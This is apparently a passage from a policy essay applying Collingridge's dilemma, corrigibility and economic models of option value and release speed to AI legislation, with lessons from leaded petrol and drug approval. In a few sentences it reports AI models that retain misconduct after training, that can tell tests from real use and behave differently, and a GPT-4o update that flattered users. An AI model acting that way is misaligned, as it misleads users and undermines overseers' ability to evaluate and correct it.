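Collingridge's work on energy shows how planners can end up in this position without anyone behaving foolishly. Planners have to decide on power stations long before they know how much electricity people will want. Building too little causes blackouts, while building too much only wastes money, so they forecast generously. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, which appears to confirm the forecast, and the planners forecast generously again. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Because the planners worry mainly about shortages, another big station always looks safer to them than insulation or many small generators.

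Watching demand doesn't help much to expose a planning mistake, because the mistake partly shapes the demand figures. Nuclear power made errors even more expensive, since stations were large, took years to build and depended on facilities such as uranium enrichment plants. A planner might learn that demand was flat when a station was already half built. Collingridge examined the British, American and French programmes in a 1983 book and concluded that technologies this inflexible were not worth developing. He wanted research to stop on the breeder reactor, a design he thought even less flexible.

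### Choosing what can be undone

Many writers who cite the dilemma leave out Collingridge's answer to it. He thought better prediction was hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people will always make mistakes and can never fully justify a decision in advance. They should therefore prefer corrigible decisions, meaning those whose errors they can discover quickly and cheaply, and which do little damage before someone corrects them. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping options open. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less.

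A simple formula, which is not Collingridge's own, puts the parts together. Let $h$ be the harm a mistake does each month, $t_d$ the months before anyone discovers it, $t_c$ the months needed to correct it and $K$ the cost of the remedy. The mistake then costs

$$C = h\,(t_d + t_c) + K.$$

Suppose a city council uses an AI model to sort benefit claims, and the model wrongly rejects some, doing harm worth 10 units a month. If the council dismisses its caseworkers and audits the model once a year, it may take 12 months to find the error. Hiring new staff then takes 6 months and costs 100, so the total cost is 280. If the council instead keeps enough caseworkers to recheck a sample every month, it finds the error in a month and returns to the old procedure in another month, at a cost of 5. The total is then 25, which is 255 less. The extra staff cost 2 a month, or 72 over three years, so keeping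 them is worth it if the chance of such an error in that time is above 72/255, or about 28 percent.

Croy attacks the theory at that last step. Somebody has to supply the 28 percent and the 10 a month, and Collingridge says nobody can in the early days. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could price a system for monitoring it either. Mistakes are inevitable, but they may be rare or trivial, in which case the money for catching them would be wasted. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable.

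Collingridge replied that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what conditions it will face. That is about half right. The council can estimate $t_c$ and $K$ by finding out how long hiring takes and what it costs. It can't get $h$ or the chance of error this way, and it can estimate $t_d$ only for the kinds of error it thinks to look for. So it can use the test to rank two plans of similar price, but not to decide how much to spend on caution. Croy proposes, more modestly, to ensure that some of the alternatives under development are corrigible and to pursue a varied set while knowledge is scarce.

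### An opaque model, and a law about it

Opacity worsens two terms in the formula. Discovery takes longer, because people have to wait for a fault to show in the model's behaviour. Repair is also less certain. When Anthropic trained one model on near copies of its test scenarios, most of the model's misconduct remained. But a developer can withdraw a model without understanding it, as OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update showed.

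The dependable remedy for problems with an opaque technology, then, is to replace it, which requires keeping the previous version available and keeping people who can still do the work. It also requires care with steps that nobody can reverse. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, whatever it learns later, and an AI agent that sends payments is harder to correct than one that only drafts them.

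If the first mistake is a catastrophe, $h$ is so large that discovering the mistake quickly does not help. Collingridge's advice then was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. His answer is usually an alternative to precaution, but for the worst dangers it becomes a form of precaution. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) warn in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that his criteria, taken seriously, could mean that nobody develops new technologies at all.

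Laws can also be hard to undo, and the same test applies to them. A mistaken ban may go undetected for a long time, because people don't know they are missing a useful product that nobody built. Correcting a law may also be slow, because by then firms have paid to comply, an agency has hired staff, and the companies that could afford the rules may want to keep them as a barrier to those that couldn't. Mistakes in a reporting duty are easier to detect and correct. Officials can see within a year or so whether anyone uses the reports, and a developer that no longer has to file them has lost little.

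Legislators can make a costlier law easier to correct by giving it an expiry date or letting an agency adjust its thresholds. But a developer may put off expensive safety work if it expects the law to lapse, and an agency that can easily tighten a threshold can also loosen it under pressure from industry.

A decision not to legislate must also be corrigible, which it is if somebody is monitoring for harm and a legislature could still act on the findings. Without monitoring, a mistaken decision to wait is hard to discover, and it gets harder to correct as the technology spreads. Collingridge's reasoning therefore gives a government that wants to wait on licensing a particular reason to require incident reports now.

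In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review (2026), the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reach a similar position without using Collingridge's vocabulary. They compare waiting for clarity about AI to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They also argue that lawmakers get more than one chance, since people can change rules when they know more. But they think revising rules is difficult, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability. They were writing in response to the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act before all of it had come into force. That plan shows that a legislature can reopen a law quickly, though by their account American pressure, not new evidence, did much to reopen this one.

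### What time does not teach

The history of lead in petrol suggests that waiting may not bring the knowledge that the dilemma seems to promise. Thomas Midgley announced in December 1921 that a little lead would stop car engines knocking, according to Sutton, a historian writing in Chemistry World. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, soon warned that lead poisoning would develop gradually and insidiously, as the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts. More than half a century later, in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, McEvoy (1979) judged the evidence of harm at everyday levels inconclusive and thought that conclusive proof might never come.

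Part of the trouble was that a few experts dominated lead research. Collingridge called this kind of dominance the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority. Kehoe had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. British city dwellers had 10 to 25. Kehoe also found up to 15 in Mexican villagers living far from any industrial source, took this to be a natural level, and inferred that the cities were safe. Another scientist, Clair Patterson, argued that the natural level was nearer 0.2, which would make the villagers' blood a poor guide to what was safe. Collingridge also blamed secrecy and unequal funding for keeping such experts' errors hidden. Outside researchers who study frontier AI models today have a related difficulty, since developers keep many of their test results private.

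McEvoy did not conclude that the government had to wait. Nobody could value the benefit of cutting lead, but engineers could estimate the cost quite well. So in the thesis McEvoy ranked measures by their cost per microgram of lead removed from people's blood, and suggested treating the cost of a cheap one as an insurance premium. Acting on a groundless fear would waste some money, while failing to act on a justified one might leave children with permanent damage. McEvoy left it to politicians to decide whether the premium was too high, and mentioned cancer research as another use for the money.

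Lead also counts against the claim that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects. Henderson foresaw lead's effects, and the difficulty was getting others to accept the forecast. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the general case from about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. A new product often does harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel or releasing a known pollutant, and regulators can plan for that even if the product is new to them. They had more trouble when the way something did harm was newly discovered, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then widely used gases, destroy the ozone layer.

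The article also disputes Collingridge's favourite example, nuclear power. Engineers could not fully calculate its risks, but they built in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent organisations ran the plants. The only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, was projected to cause no deaths. This is good evidence that control can work without complete knowledge. However, Collingridge also objected to nuclear power's cost and lead times, and a good safety record doesn't resolve that objection. The safety method also transfers only partly to AI. A few firms train the most capable models, which makes control easier, but millions of people decide how to use them.

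Liebert and Schmidt doubt the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power. Collingridge is vague about when "early" ends. He considers only knowledge of consequences, although people can examine a research programme's intentions and potential while it is still being planned. He also treats control as something politicians impose on a technology from outside, although researchers and many others shape it from within. This critique fits AI quite well. Developers state publicly what they are trying to build, so legislators can debate the aim before anyone can measure the results.

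Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but think his neglect of power is a serious omission. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they could prevail against stronger interests. Genus and Stirling add that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which need large and urgent action. Governments may also like the features that make a technology inflexible, since big plants run by experts suit central control. A minister could therefore use a test of corrigibility to find the choice that is easier to undo and still have no reason to prefer it.

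### Does opacity deepen the dilemma?

Scholars who apply the dilemma to AI disagree about whether opacity is part of it. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, lists "black-box operational opacity" among the features that make the dilemma worse, along with rapid development, spread across sectors and cascading failures. Shen focuses mainly on a second problem, rivalry between states. Governments use national security to justify export controls and similar measures, often on biased judgements of risk, which makes it harder for them to learn from one another's rules. If that is right, Croy's advice to try a variety of approaches would yield less knowledge than it should.

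Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems make it harder for regulators to anticipate harm or step in early, and that many agencies lack the expertise to audit such models.

Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, treats opacity as a problem of accountability instead. Officials must be able to answer for their decisions about citizens, so the law should limit their use of opaque processes, however accurate. Chesterman also discusses Collingridge, including his advice to keep decisions reversible, which Chesterman compares to the problem of shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser depart further from Shen, writing that experts understand how generative AI works and that the uncertainty lies in its long-term effects on human decisions. This overstates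 how well experts understand model internals, but correcting it would not undermine their argument about long-term effects.

The information half of Collingridge's dilemma concerns the effects of a technology once millions of people use it, and a full explanation of an AI model's internals would leave most of those effects uncertain. Engineers in 1908 could explain every part of a car, but this did not help anyone predict suburbs or smog. Opacity adds uncertainty about the model's own behaviour. Car makers knew that a car would not behave differently under inspection, whereas some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and so could behave differently in each. Opacity therefore worsens the information problem most for harms that begin with unexpected model behaviour, and least for harms such as fraud or dependence on chatbots, which come from how people use a model that works as intended.

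The two kinds of ignorance also differ in whether wider use reduces them. As more people use AI models, researchers learn how the models affect users, with some harm to those users. Understanding the weights takes research, which legislators can fund without waiting for the technology to spread.

### Replaced in months, depended on for years

Collingridge's examples were technologies like reactors and high-rise blocks, which stay in place once built. A frontier model may have a successor within months, which by his own criteria ought to make it easy to control. In one respect it is, since a new requirement for models can reach most users of a hosted service at the next release. A new emissions standard for cars, by contrast, reaches the roads slowly because old cars stay in use. Italy also acted quickly in an early case, temporarily banning ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its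 release in late 2022, when most people could still easily do without it.

Dependence builds up in the services around the model. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI can replace one model with another fairly cheaply, but it can't easily go back to working without one if the staff have left and nobody remembers the old procedure. Data centres are also large, expensive and slow to build, which are features that Collingridge distrusted. So a legislature could probably still change how models behave long after it had lost any practical chance of removing them from offices and hospitals. If several widely used models turned out to share a flaw, replacing one with another would not help.

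Evidence about behaviour goes out of date. Each new model may behave differently from the last in ways nobody can predict from its weights, so testers have to start again on many questions. Collingridge described a technology that people can change before they understand it, but can no longer change once they do. With AI, users can become dependent on a series of models while each one is still new. Evidence about harm lasts longer, because a scam or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot looks much the same from one model to the next, and a survey of users remains useful after their model is retired.

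Legislators who wait may learn a good deal about how AI affects people, but they can't count on models becoming stable enough for anyone to judge their behaviour with confidence. Similarly, the value economists assign to keeping a choice open depends on how fast knowledge arrives compared with how fast the choice becomes irreversible. For AI models, those two speeds may differ from one harm to the next.

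## Economic models of when to act

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to natural land that nobody could restore after development. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can dam a valley. The dam is worth 110 if built now and 100 if built in a year. The valley, left alone, is worth either 0 or 200, with equal odds, and a year of research will reveal which. Building now gains 110 and destroys a valley worth 100 on average, so the dam passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by 10. But a government that waits will build only if the valley proves worthless. That gains 100 half the time, or 50 on average, so the government should wait.

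The argument works only if there is uncertainty, the decision can't be undone, and people might learn something in the meantime. If people learned nothing from the year of research, waiting would lose the 10. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit the result to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry (1974). The original proofs covered only all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Later economists doubted that the result held much more widely, but Narain and colleagues argue that it does and that the real exceptions probably matter little in practice.

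Releasing an AI model and passing a law can both be hard to undo, so option value alone does not favour either delaying or speeding up AI legislation. Three recent economic models treat release as the step that may be irreversible, and differ mainly in how people find out about harm.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

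Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence that none is coming, and the probability falls according to

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu).$$

This equation does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman start $\mu$ at 20 percent because AI experts in a survey gave a median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk, and they wanted to include lesser misuse too. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, $\mu$ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

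A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. With the values in the working paper, the condition is

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(k-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

$Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are what the sector can produce with the new and the old technology, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The bracketed terms are what the sector loses from that day on if it cannot switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the damage ($k$ times the new output), minus what the new technology still produces. The other letters are the discount rate $\rho$ and the growth rates $g_O$ and $g_N$.

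| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance at the start that a disaster will ever come | 20% |
| Average wait for the disaster, if it is coming | 20 years |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| Damage, as a multiple of the sector's new output | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| Yearly growth of the old technology | 2% |
| Yearly growth of the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% |
| Discount rate | 4% |

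On these figures, the last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and after almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology takes longer to reach the last sector because damage grows with the technology's abilities, and the model adds up that damage forever. In the formula, the last term divides by $\rho-g_N$, which is 0.014 for the slower-growing technology and only 0.002 for the faster one, so each unit of lasting damage weighs seven times as much. By the same formula, the least harmful sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about 9 years, against 18 for the slower one.

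The decades-long waits in these results come from the assumptions at least as much as from the risk. The old and new technologies start out equally good, so waiting loses nothing at first, and at the slower growth rate the new technology is only about 27 percent better after 40 years. A technology that was much better from the start would give the least harmful sectors a reason to switch far sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge great uncertainty about the right values and present the figures as a simple example. The abstract of the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), keeps the more general claim that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

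Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms will usually adopt the technology too fast, because each firm bears only part of the damage it does. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A cruder tool, which they call a regulatory sandbox, bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free. In their model, there is always some sandbox that works better than no rule.

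They assumed, "mostly for simplicity", that learning does not depend on use, and added that people can recognise many misuses before a technology has fully spread. That is plausible for a model's ability to write malicious code, which testers can study in a laboratory. It is much less plausible for, say, the effect of chatbots on lonely people over several years.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that one assumption. In this model, harm shows only when people use the technology, and the more they use it, the likelier it is to show. A planner, meaning an imaginary government that counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses how widely to release an AI system in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit $b$ per period. With probability $\mu$ the system is harmful, and full use then also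 does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. If the planner releases a share $x$ in the first period and the system is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability $x$. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the probability of harm to

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x)+(1-\mu)}.$$

A full release settles the question, since $x=1$ makes $\tilde\mu$ zero.

Suppose the planner can withdraw the system once harm appears. Without any learning, release pays only if the expected damage $\mu d$ is smaller than $b$. With learning by doing, full release pays as long as

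$$\mu \le \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b},$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight that the planner gives to the second period. (The conference draft of January 2024 prints $d-\delta b$ at the bottom, but its own payoffs give $d+\delta b$.) If $b$ is 1, $d$ is 4 and $\delta$ is 0.9, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25 percent to about 39 percent. The planner accepts a likely loss in the first period as the price of finding out.

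If the planner can't withdraw the system, the same experiment may cause damage that society can't undo. Gans compares each case with what the planner would do if learning were impossible. An optimistic planner is one who would release the system even then, because $b$ is greater than $\mu d$.

| How people learn | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
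| By waiting, in a laboratory | No change | Slower if the planner is optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

So learning favours delay mainly for an optimist facing an irreversible step. The pessimist's result applies over a narrower range than the table suggests. With the same figures and a 27 percent chance of harm, an irreversible release would not be worthwhile without learning, but with learning, releasing about 45 percent is slightly better than releasing nothing. If the chance of harm is above roughly 29 percent, releasing nothing is again the best choice.

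Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well when the processes studied behave the same way outside, as they often do with drugs and building materials, but badly when people adapt to the product. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not what happens to homework after every pupil has one. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users had looked good in a small user trial, which suggests that even limited use can miss a problem that wide use reveals.

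### A worked example

Suppose the benefit is still 1, the damage 4 and the discount factor 0.9, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. A full release then brings an average net benefit of $1 - 0.2\times4 = 0.2$ in the first period.

If the planner can reverse the release, it withdraws a harmful system by the second period, so that system contributes nothing then. The system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it contributes 1. The total is $0.2 + 0.9\times0.8 = 0.92$.

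If the release is irreversible, a harmful system stays in place and causes a loss of 3 in the second period, which lowers the total to $0.2 + 0.9\,(0.8 - 0.2\times3) = 0.38$.

The planner can also release a share $x$ first. A safe system still brings 1 in the second period, because the planner then extends it to everyone. A harmful one loses 3 for each unit in use, which is the whole market if nobody noticed the harm (with probability $1-x$) and only $x$ if somebody did. The total is

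$$V(x) = 0.2x + 0.9\left[0.8 - 0.6\,(1 - x + x^2)\right] = 0.18 + 0.74x - 0.54x^2.$$

This is largest at $x = 0.74/1.08$, or about 69 percent, where it is worth 0.43. (The formula that the draft prints for this share would give 94 percent, which does not maximise its payoffs.)

Finally, the planner can release nothing until a laboratory has examined the system. If the laboratory never makes a mistake, the first period brings 0 and the second brings $0.9\times0.8 = 0.72$.

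| Choice | First period | Second period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, reversible | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Full release, irreversible | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Release of 69%, irreversible | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Wait for a perfect laboratory | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Real laboratories miss some harmful systems. If the laboratory catches a harmful system with probability $c$, waiting is worth $0.18 + 0.54c$, which is better than the partial release only if $c$ is at least about 47 percent. If the laboratory catches 30 percent of harmful systems, the planner does better to release to part of the market and watch what happens.

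The example shows that opacity can count against waiting, because the value of holding back a model comes entirely from what research will reveal in the meantime. If opacity means that laboratories will go on missing most dangerous behaviour, the planner gains little by waiting and has to choose between releasing the model gradually and not releasing it at all. The common argument that society should hold back AI models until researchers understand their internals therefore depends on how much laboratories can detect, which is an empirical matter and varies by type of harm.

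The result also depends heavily on the chance of harm. At 10 percent, an irreversible full release is worth 1.14, while waiting for even a perfect laboratory is worth 0.81. The two are equal at about 15 percent, so a planner who raises the estimate from 10 to 20 percent should switch from releasing everything to releasing nothing yet. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

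### A speed limit

People get information about AI by scaling it up and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of information. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology over time and can't scale it back. The two kinds of information may depend on each other, as when a side effect becomes visible only if many people have used a product for several years.

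Suppose, in the example, that the laboratory catches 47 percent of harmful systems and that its chance of catching one is independent of whether users notice the harm. The best plan is then to release about 41 percent and keep testing. This plan is worth 0.48, more than either the partial release or waiting alone. The first release should be smaller if the laboratory catches more harmful systems, and once it catches about 69 percent, it is best to release nothing at first.

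A regulator who wants to enforce such a plan may know less than the firm does. The firm may also care less about harm, or gain more from success, than the rest of society. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case these assumptions allow about what the firm knows and wants. They arrive at an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and decides for itself.

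The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. A firm that knows nothing more goes up to the cap, which produces the regulator's own plan. No rule could do better with such a firm, so no rule can guarantee a better result. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap. Since a bad outcome hurts the firm relatively less than it hurts society, anything that makes the firm hold back is an even stronger reason for society to want it to. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

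In the earlier example, suppose a firm gets the whole benefit of 1 but bears only 2 of the damage of 4. If it has no private information about the system, it wants an immediate full release, which is worth 0.38 to society. A first-period cap of 69 percent raises that to 0.43. If the firm has run perfect tests, it won't release a harmful system, because it would lose money on it. It will release a safe one up to the cap and then to everyone. Release under the same cap is then worth about 1.27 to society, although the regulator has learned nothing from the firm's tests.

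A tax on the firm could offer the same guarantee only if it set the same cap and did not, on balance, charge the firm for going up to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, for a technology with a finite number of levels, that the plain speed limit is the only such rule the regulator would never have reason to replace later with something clearly better. This matters because a firm may behave differently if it expects the regulator to change the rule.

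The guarantee depends on the assumption that a harmful technology is also bad for the firm, though less so. If the firm bore damage of 0.5 instead of 2, it would profit from a harmful system and have no reason to stop even if its tests revealed the harm. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out developers who would prefer to go slower but expect a rival to release first. A regulator would have to deal with both problems by other means, such as liability or rules that bind every developer.

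The theorem also does not determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that open, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limits. They comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. With hindsight they think it "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. That is weak evidence about whether the pause was a bad idea at the time, since in the worked example an irreversible full release turns out well 80 percent of the time and is still worse than waiting for a good laboratory.

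### The speed of adoption and the date of a law

All three models determine how fast a technology should spread, not when a legislature should pass a law. People who cite them in debates about legislation easily confuse the two, but fast adoption can require an early law, and slow adoption can happen without one.

Gans's case for fast release assumes that someone notices the harm and someone then withdraws the system. In the example, a reversible release is worth 0.92 because full use reveals every harmful system by the second period. If users and officials notice only half of them, the release is worth 0.65. Raising the detection rate from half to all therefore adds 0.27, more than the average benefit of the entire first period. If everyone can see the harm but no official can order a withdrawal and the firm still profits, the release is worth 0.38, the same as if it were technically irreversible.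 Legislatures can provide incident reporting and powers of withdrawal, but these must be in place before the release to have this effect.

Gans discusses other ways a government can prepare. One is a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for private regulators, which governments would license and judge by results, so that somebody can respond quickly when harm appears. Another is a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, as a defence against AI-made forgeries. If such measures cut the damage in the example from 4 to 2, an irreversible full release is worth 1.14, more than waiting for a perfect laboratory. Gans notes that spending on these measures is partly a substitute for learning, since a planner has less need to learn about the risk when the potential damage is smaller.

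*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), a separate model of rival technological paths, finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability makes firms consider possible harm while it is still uncertain, and leaves them free to go ahead when the benefits are large enough. This is an argument against early bans and licences but hardly one for delaying legislation, because developers can only take a future lawsuit into account if they have some idea of what a court would hold them liable for.

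The model by Acemoglu and Lensman gives a more direct reason to legislate early, because unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast from the start. But its recommended restrictions loosen over time. The sandbox opens on a set date, and the ideal tax eventually shrinks towards zero as years pass without a disaster, provided people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows. A legislature that followed this advice would soon pass a strict law that also set out how it would be relaxed.

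### When the law is hard to repeal

A law can be irreversible too, which favours waiting. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example that includes both kinds of irreversibility. A policy would stop emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton does $20 of damage every year it stays in the environment. In ten years, people will learn whether the annual damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours the policy by $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high is better than acting now by $0.087 billion.

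Small changes reverse the answer:

- If the pollution clears half as quickly, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $0.162 billion.
- If the government can recover 90 percent of the cost by repealing the policy after ten years, acting now is better by $0.098 billion.

In the second case, the point at which acting now becomes better is a recovery rate of about 75 percent.

Pindyck then makes future damage more uncertain without changing its average, so that it is either $0 or $40 a ton. If the policy is permanent, the advantage of waiting grows from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. If 90 percent of the cost is recoverable, acting now remains better by the same amount as before. This result is closely relevant to AI legislation because greater uncertainty strengthened the case for delay only when the policy was hard to undo.

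The extra uncertainty favours waiting because a government that waits avoids spending $2 billion to prevent harm that turns out to be trivial. Making the bad outcome worse while keeping the average harm the same adds nothing to the value of waiting, since the government would act against the bad outcome anyway. For AI, though, uncertainty often grows because people discover a worse danger than they had imagined, which raises the average too. The example also has no threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes permanent.

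The economist Charles Sims, who studies policies to avoid such tipping points, lists both political inflexibility and sunk costs as reasons an environmental policy can be irreversible. A legislature may thus be unable to repeal a rule even when there are no sunk costs. Sims notes that the effect of policy irreversibility is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage.

To add this problem to the worked example, suppose the legislature bans release until a perfect laboratory reports, but might fail to lift the ban after good news. Without the law, firms release everything, which is irreversible and worth 0.38. A ban that the legislature always lifts after good news is worth 0.72, so the ban is better than no law only if the chance of it getting stuck is below about 47 percent. With a laboratory that catches 80 percent of harmful systems, the limit is about 38 percent. A first-period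 cap of 69 percent, with no laboratory, improves on no law by only 0.05, and a chance of about 31 percent that the cap gets stuck would cancel the gain. If a harmful release could be reversed, and officials would reverse it, full release would be worth 0.92, more than even a ban that was sure to end on time.

Economists have applied option value to lawmaking in general. A 2004 model by Parisi and co-authors treats a new law as an investment, with costs now and uncertain benefits later. As Fagan and Khan summarise it in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model implies that lawmakers should delay to the extent that the cost of making the law cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising over time and its early benefits are small.

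A licensing scheme for frontier models meets the first condition for delay, because an agency and its tests are expensive to set up and hard to wind down. It is doubtful that the scheme meets the second, since each new model makes some of the evidence about the last one obsolete. A duty to report incidents mostly fails the test for delay, because it is corrigible in Collingridge's sense (easy to correct if it proves mistaken) and its main benefit, information, begins with the first reports.

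Waiting also discourages people from preparing for a law they expect, an effect that the simplest models leave out. In Fagan and Khan's model, a crisis may come at any time, and lawmakers choose when a preventive rule will take effect. Citizens can take precautions that make the rule more effective, such as moving near planned evacuation routes before the sea rises. The later the rule takes effect, the less they prepare, because the crisis may come first. Lawmakers who account for this should act earlier than those who treat citizens' behaviour as fixed, although acting too early still risks imposing a costly rule for a crisis that never comes.

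The model assumes that citizens' interests match the government's, which is not quite true of AI developers. Still, a developer that expects a safety standard in two years has more reason to hire testers and keep records now than one that expects nothing until the science is settled. In the model, lawmakers announce the date before the rule takes effect. A legislature can do the same with AI by passing a costly requirement well before it applies. Developers then begin to prepare, and the legislature still has time to amend or cancel the requirement before most of the cost is sunk.

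## What earlier technologies show

Unlike the planners in these economic models, who know the odds, governments have often had to regulate products without knowing them or how the products worked. They have done so most deliberately with medicines.

### Medicines without a mechanism

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to show that a drug is safe and has some efficacy, but not to explain how it works, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of research methods. The review gives the example of metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose mechanism is still unclear.

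Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found that 49 of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, about 8 percent, had an unclear mechanism. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the figure was 12 of 424, about 3 percent. The FDA may accept more uncertainty, as Lau and Seifert think, but 32 of the 49 were drugs that only the FDA approved, and companies don't always apply to both agencies. The share is higher when older drugs are included. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, put it at up to 18 percent of approved drugs.

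When nobody knows how an older prescription drug works, US law relies partly on disclosure. The drug's label must state that the information is lacking, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

Regulators can know what a drug does inside the body and still not know whether it helps patients. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, reduces amyloid plaques in the brain. Its maker, Biogen, ended both large trials early because they seemed bound to fail. The FDA still approved the drug in 2021, accepting the loss of plaques as a stand-in for benefit to patients. The EMA refused to approve it because it saw too little evidence that reducing the plaques improved patients' condition and was worried about side effects.

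Controlled trials are what allow regulators to manage without a mechanism. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. Chance decides who gets which, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. The difference between their average results,

$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y_{\text{drug}} - \bar Y_{\text{comparison}},$$

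therefore estimates the drug's effect whatever its cause. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. For the estimate to hold for later patients, the pharmacy has to sell the same compound, and doctors have to give it to similar people for the same illness. Approval covers a fixed product and stated uses for this reason, though American doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses.

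Trials still miss rare harms. As with the space shuttle's nine safe flights, a large trial in which none of $n$ patients has a certain reaction leaves true rates of up to roughly $3/n$ plausible, so a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases can't rule out a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. About a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The FDA also has a faster route, accelerated approval, for drugs with early signs of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new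 warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

### Whether a test needs a theory

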